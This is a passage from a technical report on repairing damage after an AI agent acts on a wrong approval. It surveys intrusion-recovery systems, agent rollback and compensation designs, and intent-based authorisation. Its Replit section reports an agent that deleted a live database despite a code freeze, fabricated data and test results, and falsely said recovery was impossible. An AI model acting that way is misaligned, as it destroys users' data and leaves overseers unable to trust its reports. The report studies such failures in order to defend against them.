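Suppose the company keeps its grants and accounts in one database, and every payment looks up its grant before going ahead. Approval A is then the bad transaction. The deposit read Approval A, so it is on the list. The budgeting agent read the budget after the deposit had reduced it, so the cancelled order is on the list too. Undoing actions in reverse order missed that connection, but following the reads finds it without anyone having to suspect the budgeting agent.

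The valid payment may end up on the list too. The sub-agent probably checked that the budget had enough money before paying 900 euros under approval B. If so, it read a figure that the deposit had changed, and the payment counts as affected, although it would have gone ahead with 10,000 euros in the budget just as it did with 4,000. The search finds everything the bad value could have influenced, which is a much larger set than what it did influence. In a company where every payment starts with a check of the same balance, this rule would soon mark the whole afternoon's work as damaged.

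It can also miss connections, because a database records only the reads that go through it. If the budgeting agent had learned of the deposit from an email or another agent's summary, the log would not include that connection.

### Running the innocent work again

One way to tell possible influence from real influence is to rerun the later steps without the bad one. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010), by Kim, Wang and colleagues, does this for a whole computer with a system called Retro. While the computer runs normally, Retro records an action history graph of the machine's programs and files, the actions that programs took, and what each action read and wrote.

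When an administrator identifies an unwanted action, Retro restores the files that action changed to their earlier versions. It then reruns the legitimate actions that had used the changed files, this time on the restored versions. It goes on to rerun the actions that used their outputs only if those outputs differ from before. Retro cannot rerun effects outside the machine, so it relies on compensating actions for those.

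Unlike following reads, this method shows which actions the deposit changed in the purchasing example. When the 900 euro payment runs again without the deposit, against a budget of 10,000, the result is the same, so the payment can stay. When the budgeting program runs again with that budget, it does not cancel the order, so the original cancellation was a consequence of the deposit.

Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks: two real, two designed to be difficult and six from earlier research. It could often repair the machine without help from the user. Recording the graph slowed programs by 35 to 127 per cent and produced 4 to 150 gigabytes of logs a day, depending on the workload. The lowest figures came from a website for submitting conference papers, handling traffic from the last half hour before a deadline. A company might accept its accounting software taking a third longer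 to run, but probably not more than twice as long.

Retro needs somebody to identify the bad action. Warp, which Chandra, Kim and colleagues described in *Intrusion Recovery for Database-Backed Web Applications* (2011), can work without that. If a website had a security hole, the administrator supplies the corrected code, and Warp uses it to rerun the past requests that had used the faulty code. Chandra and colleagues called this retroactive patching. An attack that depended on the hole now fails and its effects are undone, even if nobody had noticed it. Legitimate requests mostly give the same results as before.

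Warp keeps old versions of individual database rows, so it can roll back part of a table while the site stays online. It also records what users did in their browsers, including which fields they typed in, because an attack may have worked by changing the page a user saw. If a user edited a page that an attacker had defaced, Warp tries to apply the same edit to the clean page, and asks the user when the edit no longer fits. On MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, it recovered from several common kinds of attack without changes to MediaWiki's source code. Warp reduced the number of requests the server could handle by 24 to 27 per cent and stored 2 to 3.2 gigabytes a day.

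Retroactive patching would be useful after a wrong approval. The flaw at 09:00 was a rule that let a manager accept a registry extract as proof of who owns a bank account. If the company changed the rule to require confirmation from the bank, and applied it to every supplier it had approved that year, it might find other approvals that relied on the same kind of evidence. Tracing forward from approval A would miss them. But an account may have changed hands since, so the company would need to know who owned it on the day of each approval.

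### Repair between separate services

Retro and Warp both assume that one administrator controls all the records. In the purchasing example, the accounts belong to the company, but a bank holds the scheduled payment. Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich extended selective repair to such cases with Aire, in *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (2013).

Each service that uses Aire keeps its own log and repairs its own data. If a repair changes a request that the service had sent to another service, Aire sends the recipient a repair message. The message can cancel the old request, replace it with a corrected one, or add one that should have been there. The recipient then repairs its own data and may have to send repair messages to other services. If a repair changes an old response, Aire sends the repair message to the service that made the request.

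If one service is offline, the message to it waits while the others carry on with their part of the repair, so some services will have corrected their data before others. Aire treats this mixed state much as if another user had just made the changes through the service's ordinary interface, which well-written clients should already be able to handle.

One test of Aire began with a mistaken authorisation by the administrator of a login service, who switched on a debugging option that let an attacker sign in to a discussion forum as somebody else. The attacker posted a question containing code, and the forum automatically passed the code on to a separate code-sharing site. Cancelling the request that had switched on the option was enough to start repairs at all three services. Aire recovered from four attacks in total. It used 19 to 30 per cent more processor time and stored 6 to 9 kilobytes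 per request.

A repair message can change what a service has already done, so an attacker who could send one might erase a genuine payment or delete a rival's orders. Aire therefore passes the original request and the proposed change to the receiving application, which accepts or rejects the repair. A natural policy is to accept a repair only from the user on whose behalf the original request was made.

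That policy causes a problem at 15:00. The sub-agent scheduled the midnight payment with its own token, and revoking that token is one of the first things the company should do. Under a same-user rule, the company would then lack the credential it needs to cancel the payment. Aire can hold a rejected message until somebody supplies valid credentials, but the bank's deadline is nine hours away. It would be safer for the bank to record at the outset who besides the sub-agent may cancel a payment. For example, the treasurer could be allowed to cancel any payment from the company's accounts but not to make one.

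Aire's results come from services whose programmers had adapted them to work with it. A service that has not been adapted has no reason to obey a repair message and may not even understand it. The company that received the deposit has not adapted its service, so a repair message about that payment is only a request that the company can ignore.

### Tying changes to one request

All these methods require tracing each change to the request that caused it, which is hard on a busy server. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ANCORA*, argue that a single graph of everything a web server does becomes too tangled to analyse when many people use it at once. They built Ancora to separate the requests before tracing them. It begins when an intrusion detector or a human analyst identifies a malicious web request.

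Ancora adds a small piece of code to the web framework, the general-purpose software on which programmers build a site. This code writes a marker with the web request's number into the log of system calls, which programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. Markers at the start and end of a request are enough if the server handles each request in its own thread. Some servers switch among many requests within one thread, so Ancora adds a marker at each switch.

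For files, it then follows the processes that the request started, and the processes that those started. For example, an attacker may make the web application launch a download tool that saves a hidden program to disk. The application's own logs would not include the file, but the operating system records the chain from the request through the download tool to the file.

Databases need another method, because web applications keep a pool of open connections and lend them to one request after another. Each connection serves only one request at a time, and the database usually assigns one worker thread to each connection. Peng and colleagues use the system calls to find which connection a request used and when. Whatever that connection's worker did in that interval must have come from the request. In one of their attacks, the interval lasted 0.11 seconds.

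To repair the database, Ancora restores all of it from the latest backup made before the first malicious operation, then reruns all later operations except the malicious ones in their original order. It treats user files in a similar way. Program files should not change in normal operation, so it replaces altered ones with clean copies. For binary files, where leaving out a single write could corrupt the rest, it shows an administrator the history and lets them choose.

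Peng and colleagues tested ten web applications with twenty attacks based on publicly known vulnerabilities, and simulated up to 150 simultaneous users. They counted a request as accurately recovered only if Ancora identified exactly the right set of operations. Ancora's accuracy was 99.9 per cent. With 150 users, it averaged 99.81 per cent for database operations and 100 per cent for files. Sanare, an earlier system that uses machine learning to guess which operations belong together, scored 24 and 26 per cent under the same load.

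A more detailed trial used an attack on a content management system while 30 simulated users worked on the site for a minute. The users produced 385 requests, 5,398 database writes and 2,128 changes to files. The attack accounted for two of the database writes and one new file, and Ancora found exactly those. Sanare found the two writes but also wrongly flagged 13 legitimate ones and missed the file.

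In the worst case, responses took 19.8 per cent longer and the server handled 17.8 per cent fewer queries per second. The delay stayed below 5 per cent for seven of the ten applications. Storage is the larger overhead, averaging 580 kibibytes per request. A site with a million requests a day would need almost 600 gigabytes for each day that must remain repairable. Aire, which works with the application's own requests instead of system calls, needed about a hundredth of that storage per request, though it was tested on different applications. Recovery was quick, taking 9 seconds on average and 46 at most with 1,000 database operations.

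The few errors arose mainly because the logging tool lost events under heavy load. They are troubling because an operation missing from the log leaves no gap for an administrator to notice.

The 99.9 per cent also measures only how well Ancora finds the operations of requests that somebody has already labelled malicious, not whether the repair is complete. Ancora follows the processes that a request started, but it does not trace later requests that read the request's data. In the trial above, the attacker planted code in a page template, and the server ran it when a user later visited the page. Peng and colleagues labelled both requests as malicious before they started the recovery.

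For the company, this would leave step 7 unrepaired. Ancora could remove the deposit from the accounts and keep the 900 euro payment. But the budgeting agent cancelled the order in a separate request, which Ancora would treat as legitimate and replay, cancelling the order again. Ancora replays the database commands in the log without checking whether the application would still issue them. A command that subtracts 900 from the current balance would use the repaired balance, but a command that marks an order as cancelled does the same thing whatever the balance.

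Peng and colleagues describe further limits of Ancora. A proxy between the application and the database breaks the link between connection and worker. Ancora does not cover message queues, where a job such as the midnight payment might be waiting. It can identify calls to an outside service such as a payment provider but cannot reverse them, so someone has to compensate for them by hand.

Ancora's request number is still a good idea to borrow. It marks related changes to files and data, much as Griffiths and Wade let a manager label a chain of grants so that it could be withdrawn as a whole. An agent's task runs for hours over many requests, so its marker would have to be the approval, passed along with every call. The deposit would then be labelled A and the smaller payment B, whichever agent made them.

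### When a language model takes part in the replay

Re-execution relies on a program doing the same thing again when it gets the same input. Ordinary programs depart from this in small ways, for example when they read the clock or draw a random number. Warp handles this by storing those values during the original run and supplying them again in the replay. When an agent uses a language model, its decision about what to do can also change. The model usually picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt can lead to a different plan. Turning the randomness down narrows the range, but a hosted model may still answer differently, for example because the provider has since replaced it.

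Variation in the model's output does the most damage to the rule that stops a repair from spreading. Retro stops when a repeated action gives the same output as before. Suppose an agent's task has ten later steps that the wrong approval did not influence, and each has a 90 per cent chance of coming out the same when it runs again. The chance that all ten come out the same is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. In roughly two cases out of three, the repair would report the model's own variation as a consequence of the approval and then "correct" work that was fine.

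Storing the model's answers solves part of this. If a step's input is unchanged, the replay can use the stored answer instead of calling the model. Comparing the agent's actions rather than its wording also helps. Two runs that explain a payment in different words but send 900 euros to the same account have the same outcome.

But a repair has to deal with the steps whose input changed, and no stored answer exists for them. The budgeting agent made its decision on the basis of 4,000 euros, and there is no record of what it would have decided with 10,000. Running it again gives one possible decision, and a second run may give another. Korth and colleagues used a single hypothetical run as their standard, but here there are many possible runs, and a compensation can match some of them and not others.

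The company could run the budgeting agent twenty times with each figure. If the agent kept the order in nineteen of the runs with 10,000 euros but only one with 4,000, the deposit was very probably the reason for the cancellation. If it cancelled about half the time with either figure, the deposit hardly mattered, and the company has a separate problem, which is that the agent makes inconsistent decisions from the same figure. Either result would help a person decide whether to order the goods again, though it can't settle what would have happened that day.

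These trial runs must use a copy of the accounts and stand-ins for the bank and the mail server. Otherwise, the agent might make real purchases during a trial.

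## Agents on live systems and the first tools for undoing their work, from July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he claimed that the agent deleted the production database, which holds a company's live data, although he had told it not to change any code without permission. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry adds that this reportedly happened during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software, and after repeated instructions. The agent also reportedly produced fake data and made-up test results.

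Lemkin had withdrawn the agent's permission by declaring a freeze, but no software enforced the freeze, so the database went on accepting the agent's commands.

Afterwards the agent falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data "manually", which probably means that he started the rollback himself. Vanlightly, in an essay that covers repair after AI goes wrong, also recounts that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice, ran the rollback and got his data back.

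Lemkin thought that the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described them. The false answer could have done as much harm as the deletion, because an owner who believes the data is gone may start rebuilding it by hand or let the last good backup expire. Checking the system that stores the backups is safer than relying on the agent's account of them, which is only generated text.

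Rollback of this kind can also erase valid records. According to the documentation that The Stack quotes, returning to an earlier checkpoint discards every later change, whether the user or the agent made it, along with the agent's conversation. If the purchasing company returned its accounts to their state at 08:59, it would remove the supplier record but also the entry for the valid 900 euro payment, which the bank has already made. The conversation might be the only record of why the agent made any payment, so a company should copy its logs elsewhere before it restores a checkpoint. Restoring the company's own systems also won't recover the deposit or the drawings.

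According to Fortune, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced three changes: automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system, and a planning-only mode in which the agent cannot change live code. Separating the databases seems the most valuable change because it works even when the agent ignores an instruction.

### Planning the compensation with the task

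Several research systems build undo steps into the agent's work instead of relying on a general checkpoint. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga, a method from 1987, to tasks that a language model plans. In the original method, a programmer pairs every step with a compensating action.

Their worked example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of 5,000 dollars.

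1. The language model drafts itineraries, and the user picks one.
2. The system turns the itinerary into a series of bookings. Each has a compensation, such as cancelling the hotel, and a rule for checking the result.
3. It makes the bookings in order and stores the inputs, the results, the model's reasoning and the dependencies between steps.
4. If a booking fails, or a check rejects it, the system compensates for the earlier bookings in reverse order. It then replans the part of the trip that the failure affected.

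The dependencies form a graph, in which each entry names two steps and the condition under which the second depends on the first. For example, a hotel booking might depend on a flight if the flight lands that day. After a failure, the system follows the graph to find which compensations it needs. Separate validation agents do the checking, and each receives only a small part of the record because models tend to lose track of facts in long texts.

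In SagaLLM, the language model makes the plan. According to Perera and colleagues, who later tested SagaLLM against their own system, the model also writes the code that carries out the plan, chooses the compensation for each tool and finds the inputs it needs. The fixed part is a stack of compensations, which the code runs from the latest to the earliest.

Chang and Geng tried four language models on four of the eleven problems in their planning benchmark, REALM-Bench. In one problem, a family is preparing a Thanksgiving dinner for 6 p.m. when a relative reports that his plane will land three hours late. Claude 3.7's revised schedule left the turkey unattended in the oven, allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive and moved dinner to 6:30. In another, an accident at 1 p.m. triples travel times to and from an airport. DeepSeek R1 then sent a driver to the airport just after 1 p.m., although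 he had already arrived there at 12:40.

A model that changes its account of past actions in this way is an unreliable source for what needs to be undone. SagaLLM therefore keeps a permanent log of completed actions outside the model, which is probably the part of the design most worth copying for handling wrong approvals.

The evidence that the whole system works is much weaker. Chang and Geng compare individual schedules and give no success rates, and their table summarising SagaLLM's advantages uses words such as "Always" and "Guaranteed". They write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but GPT-o1 also produced a feasible schedule. They faulted it for not establishing whether the car had already passed the accident. The four problems are also about timetables and did not involve recovering money, such as a hotel payment, so a compensation meant little more than removing an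 appointment from a schedule.

### Recovering from a log

Robust Agent Compensation (RAC), a system by Perera and colleagues, sits between an existing agent and its tools. It leaves the planning to the agent and records what the agent does.

1. Before each tool call, RAC writes an entry in a log with the tool, its inputs and the status "pending". Afterwards it adds the result and marks the call as completed or failed.
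2. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, RAC waits and tries again.
3. If that does not help, a language model looks for another way to do the same thing, and RAC tries it.
4. If that fails too, RAC rebuilds the sequence of completed calls from the log, reverses it and runs a compensation for each call.
5. It gives the agent a summary of what happened, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

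Fixed code controls the order of these steps and the order of the rollback. The language model helps to tell temporary errors from permanent ones, suggests the alternatives and picks any compensations that haven't been declared in advance. A developer can declare in the agent's settings that "cancel flight" undoes "book flight", or the tool's maker can declare it once in the tool's description, using Perera and colleagues' proposed addition to the Model Context Protocol (a common standard by which agents discover tools). In most of their tests, though, the model found the compensations itself, so the rollback depended more on the model's judgement than the algorithm suggests.

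The paper compares RAC with SagaLLM, with a plain agent that chooses one step at a time, and with the same agent given a prompt instruction to recover from failures. All four used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. RAC succeeded in 97, 100 and 99 per cent of these tasks respectively, SagaLLM in 97, 98 and 100 per cent, and the plain agent in 82, 90 and 45 per cent.

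An agent can succeed on τ²-bench by handing the customer over to a human, as long as it leaves nothing half-done. SagaLLM fully completed only 2 per cent of the telecom tasks, while RAC completed 99 per cent. RAC was slower on these tasks, at 58 seconds against 32, and used 176,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) against 100,000. Because RAC did so much more of the work, the extra time and tokens are weak evidence about its efficiency.

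On five REALM-Bench problems the plain agent succeeded in every run, which leaves no room for a recovery system to do better. The difference there was in cost. One problem took SagaLLM 250,000 tokens and nearly 11 minutes, while RAC needed 10,000 tokens and 15 seconds. (For another of the five, Perera and colleagues report three successes out of three for RAC in one table and one out of three in another.)

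They then wrote three problems with failures that the task description does not mention. These are more useful because real failures rarely come with a warning. The table shows how many runs out of three succeeded.

| Problem | Plain agent | Agent told to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
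| The third of three flight bookings always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The flight problem is the closest to this report's subject. Two bookings succeed, and the agent has to cancel both because of a later event. RAC succeeded twice, though it recorded 15 compensations for a job that needed two. Perera and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, and suspect that hallucination is why all four systems failed in all three runs. Three runs per problem are too few to conclude much more than that a stronger model did not solve the problem by itself.

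The comparison with SagaLLM needs some caution because Perera and colleagues could not get its published code to run, got no reply from Chang and Geng, and repaired the code as best they could. When the machine was permanently broken, the repaired version, run without limits on tokens and replanning, went through ten rounds of replanning, used 5 million tokens and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. On a live system, each compensation could have been a cancellation or a refund request.

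### Undoing what makes things worse

An action can also run without error and leave the system in a worse state, a familiar risk for the engineers who keep large online services running. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents built to do part of that job. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, a third tries to fix it, and an undo agent reverses attempts that make matters worse.

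STRATUS needs a number for "worse". It calculates the severity of a state *s* as

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

where *A* is the set of active alerts, *V* the set of broken service guarantees and *L* the set of machines that are out of action. The weights *w* express how much each kind of trouble matters. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

The repair agent works in transactions of at most 20 commands. STRATUS records the starting state, runs the commands and recalculates the severity. If the severity has risen or the system has crashed, the undo agent restores the starting state. Otherwise, the changes stay. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty software version raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS restores the starting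 state.

Each transaction either ends at a severity no higher than where it began or returns to its starting point, so the severity after any number of transactions cannot exceed the initial severity. Chen and colleagues call this guarantee transactional non-regression. It covers only the states between transactions, so the service's customers still experience the severity of 30, even if no other agent sees it.

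The language models diagnose the fault and propose commands that might repair it. Fixed code controls the order in which agents act, which agents may change anything, and how to undo changes. It keeps a stack of actions, each stored with the earlier state of the objects it changed. If an agent deletes one component and then changes another twice, the undo agent reverses the second change, then the first, and then restores the deleted component. Chen and colleagues describe the undo agent as "arguably not intelligent", which seems appropriate for restoring a live system.

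The guarantee also depends on every undo working perfectly. STRATUS tries to ensure this by refusing any command it cannot reverse, or by replacing it with one it can. For example, it replaces a command to delete a file with one that moves the file to a backup volume. The approach suits Kubernetes, a platform on which operators describe the state they want and the software brings the system into line with it. Operations on such a platform can often be undone by resubmitting the old description. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an application's own data and its interactions with outside systems may need more elaborate compensating actions.

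With three different models, STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many failure-repair problems as the best earlier agents on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Chen and colleagues credit much of this to the agent's ability to try a repair, undo it and try another. These results come from benchmarks rather than data centres, and *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on reliability, found that the evidence for reversible agent actions and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test installations.

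### Committing only what passes a check

STRATUS applies its changes before checking them. A more cautious design keeps changes isolated until they pass a check, and *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) sets out conditions for this. It defines a transaction as a series of steps, each consisting of the model's context, its action and the feedback it receives. The transaction commits only if the result meets the task's conditions and breaks no standing rule. Otherwise, the system rolls back the transaction's effects or compensates for them.

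They built a version for data analysis called ACID-Agent, after the four properties that databases traditionally guarantee (atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability). In each cycle, the agent explores the data without changing anything, then writes and runs code, and the system checks the result. If the cycle passes, its results are added to the workspace and to the agent's memory. If it fails, the system discards the attempt, keeps it out of the agent's memory and allows up to two more attempts.

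The check combines three signals: errors while the code runs, a language model's criticism of the result, and a measure of confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each token it might write next, and Sun and colleagues define its confidence in a text of *n* tokens as

$$\text{confidence} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i*. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the confidence is about 0.71. The system measures the confidence in a piece of code twice, once with the evidence from the exploration in view and once without it. If the code follows from the evidence, the evidence should make a clear difference. When the difference is too small (below 0.50 for code), the system concludes that the agent may have been guessing and starts the cycle again.

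The main model chooses how to explore and what code to write, and a model also extracts its decisions and criticises the outcome. Fixed thresholds determine whether to commit. Providers of large models often withhold token probabilities, so Sun and colleagues calculated the confidence with a local model several hundred times smaller than the model whose work it checks.

On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-science tasks that draw on 1,700 files, ACID-Agent scored 74.6 and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, scored 64.0 when both used Qwen3.5. With GLM-5.2, a stronger model, ACID-Agent's lead shrank to 3.2 points (77.4 against 74.2), and it cost 61 cents per task against 12 for Claude Code.

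In a further test, Sun and colleagues let failed attempts stay in the workspace and the memory, and ACID-Agent's score on the environmental tasks fell from 90.0 to 78.3. Undoing an agent's work therefore has to include cleaning up its memory. If the purchasing company reversed the deposit but left the supplier in the agent's notes as "approved and paid", the agent might well rely on that note when it starts the next order.

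None of these tasks sends anything to the outside world. Sun and colleagues propose ready-made tools that would automatically compensate for outside effects, but present them as a goal. A failed attempt is easy to discard when it is a file in a workspace, but a deposit would be harder to undo.

### Judging reversibility before the step

When an action can't be discarded afterwards, the obvious alternative is to check beforehand whether it can be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with a gate in front of an agent's tools. A person first uses five relations to describe how each tool that changes anything could be reversed.

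| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool undoes the action exactly | *w* |
| Bounded | The action is reversible while some condition holds | *w*, or 0 if the condition fails |
| Compensation | Another tool offsets the action at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| Consumption | The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| Outside effect | The action reaches somebody outside, as an email does | 0 |

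The weight *w*, at most 1, is how confident the person is in the description. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR reads the current state of the database and searches backwards through the descriptions for a sequence that would undo the call. A sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or the score is below 0.80.

Suppose somebody is 90 per cent confident that a refund offsets a payment and estimates the loss at 10 per cent. The score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is above POLAR's threshold of 0.80, so the payment goes ahead. If the estimated loss is 20 per cent, the score is 0.72 and POLAR blocks the payment. Among the logged airline decisions for which POLAR had found at least one possible undo, 37 per cent reached the 0.80 threshold. All of them would have reached a threshold of 0.50, but only 18 per cent would have reached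 0.85.

The agent's model proposes the call, and a person has written the descriptions. Fixed code does the search and applies the threshold, with no language model involved in the decision, so every refusal is easy to explain. The undo may still fail, because POLAR never runs the sequence to check that it works.

Kang and colleagues tried POLAR with six models on the three parts of τ²-bench, running 50 tasks three times for each combination of model and part. The average score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. The four weaker models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger models mostly did worse. On the retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. In that part, POLAR most often refused calls for returns and exchanges, which customers may have good reason to want.

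A further experiment makes even the gains hard to interpret. Kang and colleagues limited the descriptions to exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so POLAR refused almost every change, yet the score of their main test model rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full descriptions. On this evidence, looking for a way to undo changes may be no better than stopping a weak agent from making them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the benchmark does not measure how much harm is prevented.

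### A payment that succeeds under a wrong approval

Every step of the purchasing example succeeds, so a mechanism triggered by failure would not start until the bank check, after the work it would have to undo is finished.

| System | What starts an undo | What it could do at 15:00 |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A failed step, a failed check or a reported disruption | Follow the dependencies in its own plan |
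| RAC | An error from a tool or agent, or one that a user-written prompt detects | Reverse everything in an agent's log |
| STRATUS | A transaction that raises the severity | Nothing, since the transactions have committed |
| ACID-Agent | A cycle that fails its check | Restore earlier versions of its own workspace |
| POLAR | Nothing; it only refuses calls in advance | Nothing |

Three of these systems check successful steps. RAC lets users write prompts to check completed calls for mistakes, SagaLLM uses validation agents, and ACID-Agent measures confidence. All three would compare the deposit with the information available at that point, the registry extract, which supports the payment. ACID-Agent's measure might even favour the mistake, because it scores decisions higher when they follow closely from the evidence, even if that evidence is a convincing but false document. A check would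 need new information from the bank to catch the error.

STRATUS could in theory use a different measure of severity, such as the number of payments to accounts that belong to somebody else. But to count those at 11:00, a company would need to know which accounts belonged to somebody else, and if it had known that, it would not have made the payment.

Moving the bank check ahead of the deposit would help, provided the software around the agent handled the bank's response correctly. If the bank refused the payment because the name and the account did not match, RAC would log a failed call. It might try again, and then a language model would look for another way to pay the supplier, perhaps by card. That is the right response to a technical fault, but a mismatch is a warning that the payment details may be wrong, so developers would need to mark certain refusals as final for the whole task.

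POLAR is the only one of the five that could limit the damage even if nobody knew the approval was wrong. Sending the drawings is an outside effect with a score of 0, so POLAR would block it whether or not the account belonged to the supplier. That would also stop the agent from dealing with honest suppliers. Kang and colleagues built a milder setting that asks the user for confirmation, but could not evaluate it reliably. Here the manager would have said yes, having already accepted the extract. The scores might be better used to decide when to check the facts. The company could let the agent create the supplier record based on the extract, but require confirmation from the bank before the first irreversible step.

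Somebody could also start the existing tools by hand at 15:00. RAC's log entries would still be there, because RAC keeps them in permanent storage. But RAC reverses everything in the log, and the sub-agent's log contains the 900 euro payment under approval B as well as the deposit and the midnight payment. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that RAC cannot limit a rollback to part of the work.

Another weakness is that RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it finds no compensation for it. Perera and colleagues chose this because a rollback that stopped at every harmless action, such as printing a line of text, would be useless. RAC could therefore report a complete rollback while the supplier still has the emailed drawings. A tool's maker could prevent this by declaring that the tool has lasting effects and no compensation, so that a person is notified.

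RAC's compensations are ordinary tool calls and may need the agent's credentials. Revoking the sub-agent's token before they run could therefore block them, as it could block Aire's repair messages, unless a policy has authorised such compensations in advance.

SagaLLM's dependency graph could be more selective. If the plan had recorded "the bank has confirmed the account" as a condition of the deposit and the midnight payment, somebody could report at 15:00 that the condition was false, much as the relative reported his late flight. The system could then compensate for those two payments and leave the third alone. This works only if the plan named the condition, and a planner that named it would probably have included the check too. Like an ordinary saga, SagaLLM could not reverse the budgeting agent's cancellation of an order.

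Existing tests would not reveal most of these problems. *UndoBench* (2026) is designed to measure an agent's ability to recover separately from its ability to do a task, using 36 workflows and 36 faults from eight areas of business. A typical fault is a lost reply from a payment service that has already charged the card, so these tests too begin with something going wrong. In a test for wrong approvals, every step would succeed, and the agent would then learn that an early fact was false. The test would count the effects the agent failed to repair and the valid ones it reversed by mistake.

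If each entry in RAC's log were labelled with its approval, like the marker borrowed from Ancora, a rollback could leave the 900 euros untouched. The entry would still not show what the call was for, so nobody could tell from it whether the manager who approved a new supplier had also agreed to let the drawings leave the company.

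## Recording the intent behind a chain of requests, from October 2025

Suppose the manager had told the purchasing agent to search for a supplier but not to buy anything. That instruction would stay in the conversation, on the systems of whoever runs the agent. The bank would receive a payment request within the limit and a genuine token that allows payments, so it could not tell that the manager had ruled the payment out.

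This gap is narrower with older software. South points out that a person who clicks a button or fills in a form gives an explicit instruction that a system can record. An agent may instead get a long email thread, or a scanned invoice with a spoken comment, and must infer how much it is allowed to do. Purpose-based access control had the requester declare a purpose, but in an agent chain the requester is the agent whose conduct is in question. Several recent designs therefore try to store the user's purpose, or at least the identity of the chain, where other software can check it.

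### Approving a sentence instead of a list of permissions

South's white paper, published in October 2025, starts from the example of an analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks. Within seconds, that one instruction may lead to hundreds of calls that pause campaigns, change bids and transfer money. If the analyst had to approve each call, they would soon be approving them without reading them.

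In what South calls intent-based authorisation, the user approves a goal in ordinary language, such as booking travel for a conference, and the system turns it into narrow permissions and enforces them. Natural-language scopes apply the same idea to limits, such as letting the agent help with a report but not open confidential data. An AI model helps translate the user's wording into formal rules. Ordinary software then applies the rules the same way every time, so the agent should stay within them even if it misunderstands the wording.

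That depends on the translation from sentence to rules. The user approves the sentence but the software enforces the rules, so a mistake in the translation would go unnoticed. If "search but do not buy" became permission to use a supplier's website, the agent could also buy from the shop on that website. Zhou and Zhang would show the user the limits in the translated policy and keep a record of the version the user approved. The user would have more to read, but doing this once per task is still far better than approving hundreds of requests.

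Limits can also get lost after a correct translation. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The policy records both the summary and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would deliver any document to anyone. To rule this out, Zhou and Zhang require that

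$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

Here *P* is the approved policy, *M(P)* the credentials and rules that implement it, and ℰ the effects they allow. The function α restates those effects in the policy's own terms, and the right-hand side is everything the policy permits. The credential allows an email to Bob that the policy does not permit, so the condition fails even though the credential is valid.

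For purchases, South describes a more concrete scheme, Google's Agent Payments Protocol. The user's instruction becomes a signed Intent Mandate. When the agent finds something to buy, the user signs a Cart Mandate for that purchase. For tasks authorised in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the Intent Mandate's conditions. The two documents let an auditor compare what the user asked for with what the agent bought. They would cover the deposit in the purchasing example, but not the emailed drawings.

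### Certificates for single requests

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* deals with agents whose credentials are broader than the job at hand. A company may let an agent both read and export records because some tasks need exports, but a request to summarise this month's records does not. The paper puts a gateway between the agent and its tools and distinguishes three versions of the user's intent:

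- Expressed intent is the request as the user stated it.
- Inferred intent is what a classifier takes the request to mean.
- Authorised intent is the part of that interpretation that the company's existing permissions allow.

The gateway uses them in five steps:

1. It accepts only the user's authenticated message as a source of authority. Attachments, web pages, stored memories and the agent's earlier answers may inform the plan but cannot add permissions.
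2. A classifier, which can be a set of rules, a language model or both, assigns the request to classes such as read, create, delete or export. It also extracts limits, such as which records the agent may touch.
3. The gateway stores the result as a certificate. This includes a hash of the request (a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes), the user and application it belongs to, the classes and limits, a confidence score and an expiry time.
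4. It hides any tools that the certificate does not cover from the agent.
5. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway compares the tool, the arguments and the expected effect with the certificate. It may then execute the call, refuse it, ask the user to clarify, or hold it for review as a draft.

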